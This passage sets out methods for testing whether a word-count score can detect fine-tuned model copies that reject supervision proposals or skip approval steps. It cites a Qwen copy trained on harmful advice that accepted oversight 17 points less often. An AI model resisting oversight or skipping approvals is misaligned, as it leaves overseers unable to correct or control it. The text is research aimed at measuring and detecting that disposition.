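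In the last test, someone who hasn't seen the copies' decisions uses the scores to predict which copies will more often reject a proposal for supervision or skip an approval step. The tasks must not have been used to choose the word list. The comparison should include the style-only copies and those trained on warnings about missing oversight, because in the series of hostile answers alone, anything that rises with the dose will correlate with the decisions, even the length of the answers. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7 between scores and decisions requires about 14 copies, and a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29.

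If a score passed all five tests, she could place some trust in it for this subject and this model. She could be less sure that it would work on the original A and B, because a company's update can change style, topics and attitudes at once, and larger models may respond to fine-tuning differently. If the company offers fine-tuning as a service, she could repeat the most informative tests on version A itself.

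A rough first test wouldn't require training a model, because Kaplan offers the text of most of his models' replies to other researchers on request. With reasoning off, the Qwen copy trained entirely on harmful advice accepted oversight 17 points less often than the copy trained on correct advice. Its training text was about medicine, so it is unlikely to have taught the model new ways to write about being stopped or modified. A researcher could count the negative words near those topics in both sets of replies and compare the scores. With only thirty independent questions, the estimate would be imprecise, and finding no difference would mean little. A clearly higher score for the harmful-advice copy would be the first direct evidence that a co-occurrence measure can detect a change in disposition caused by training.
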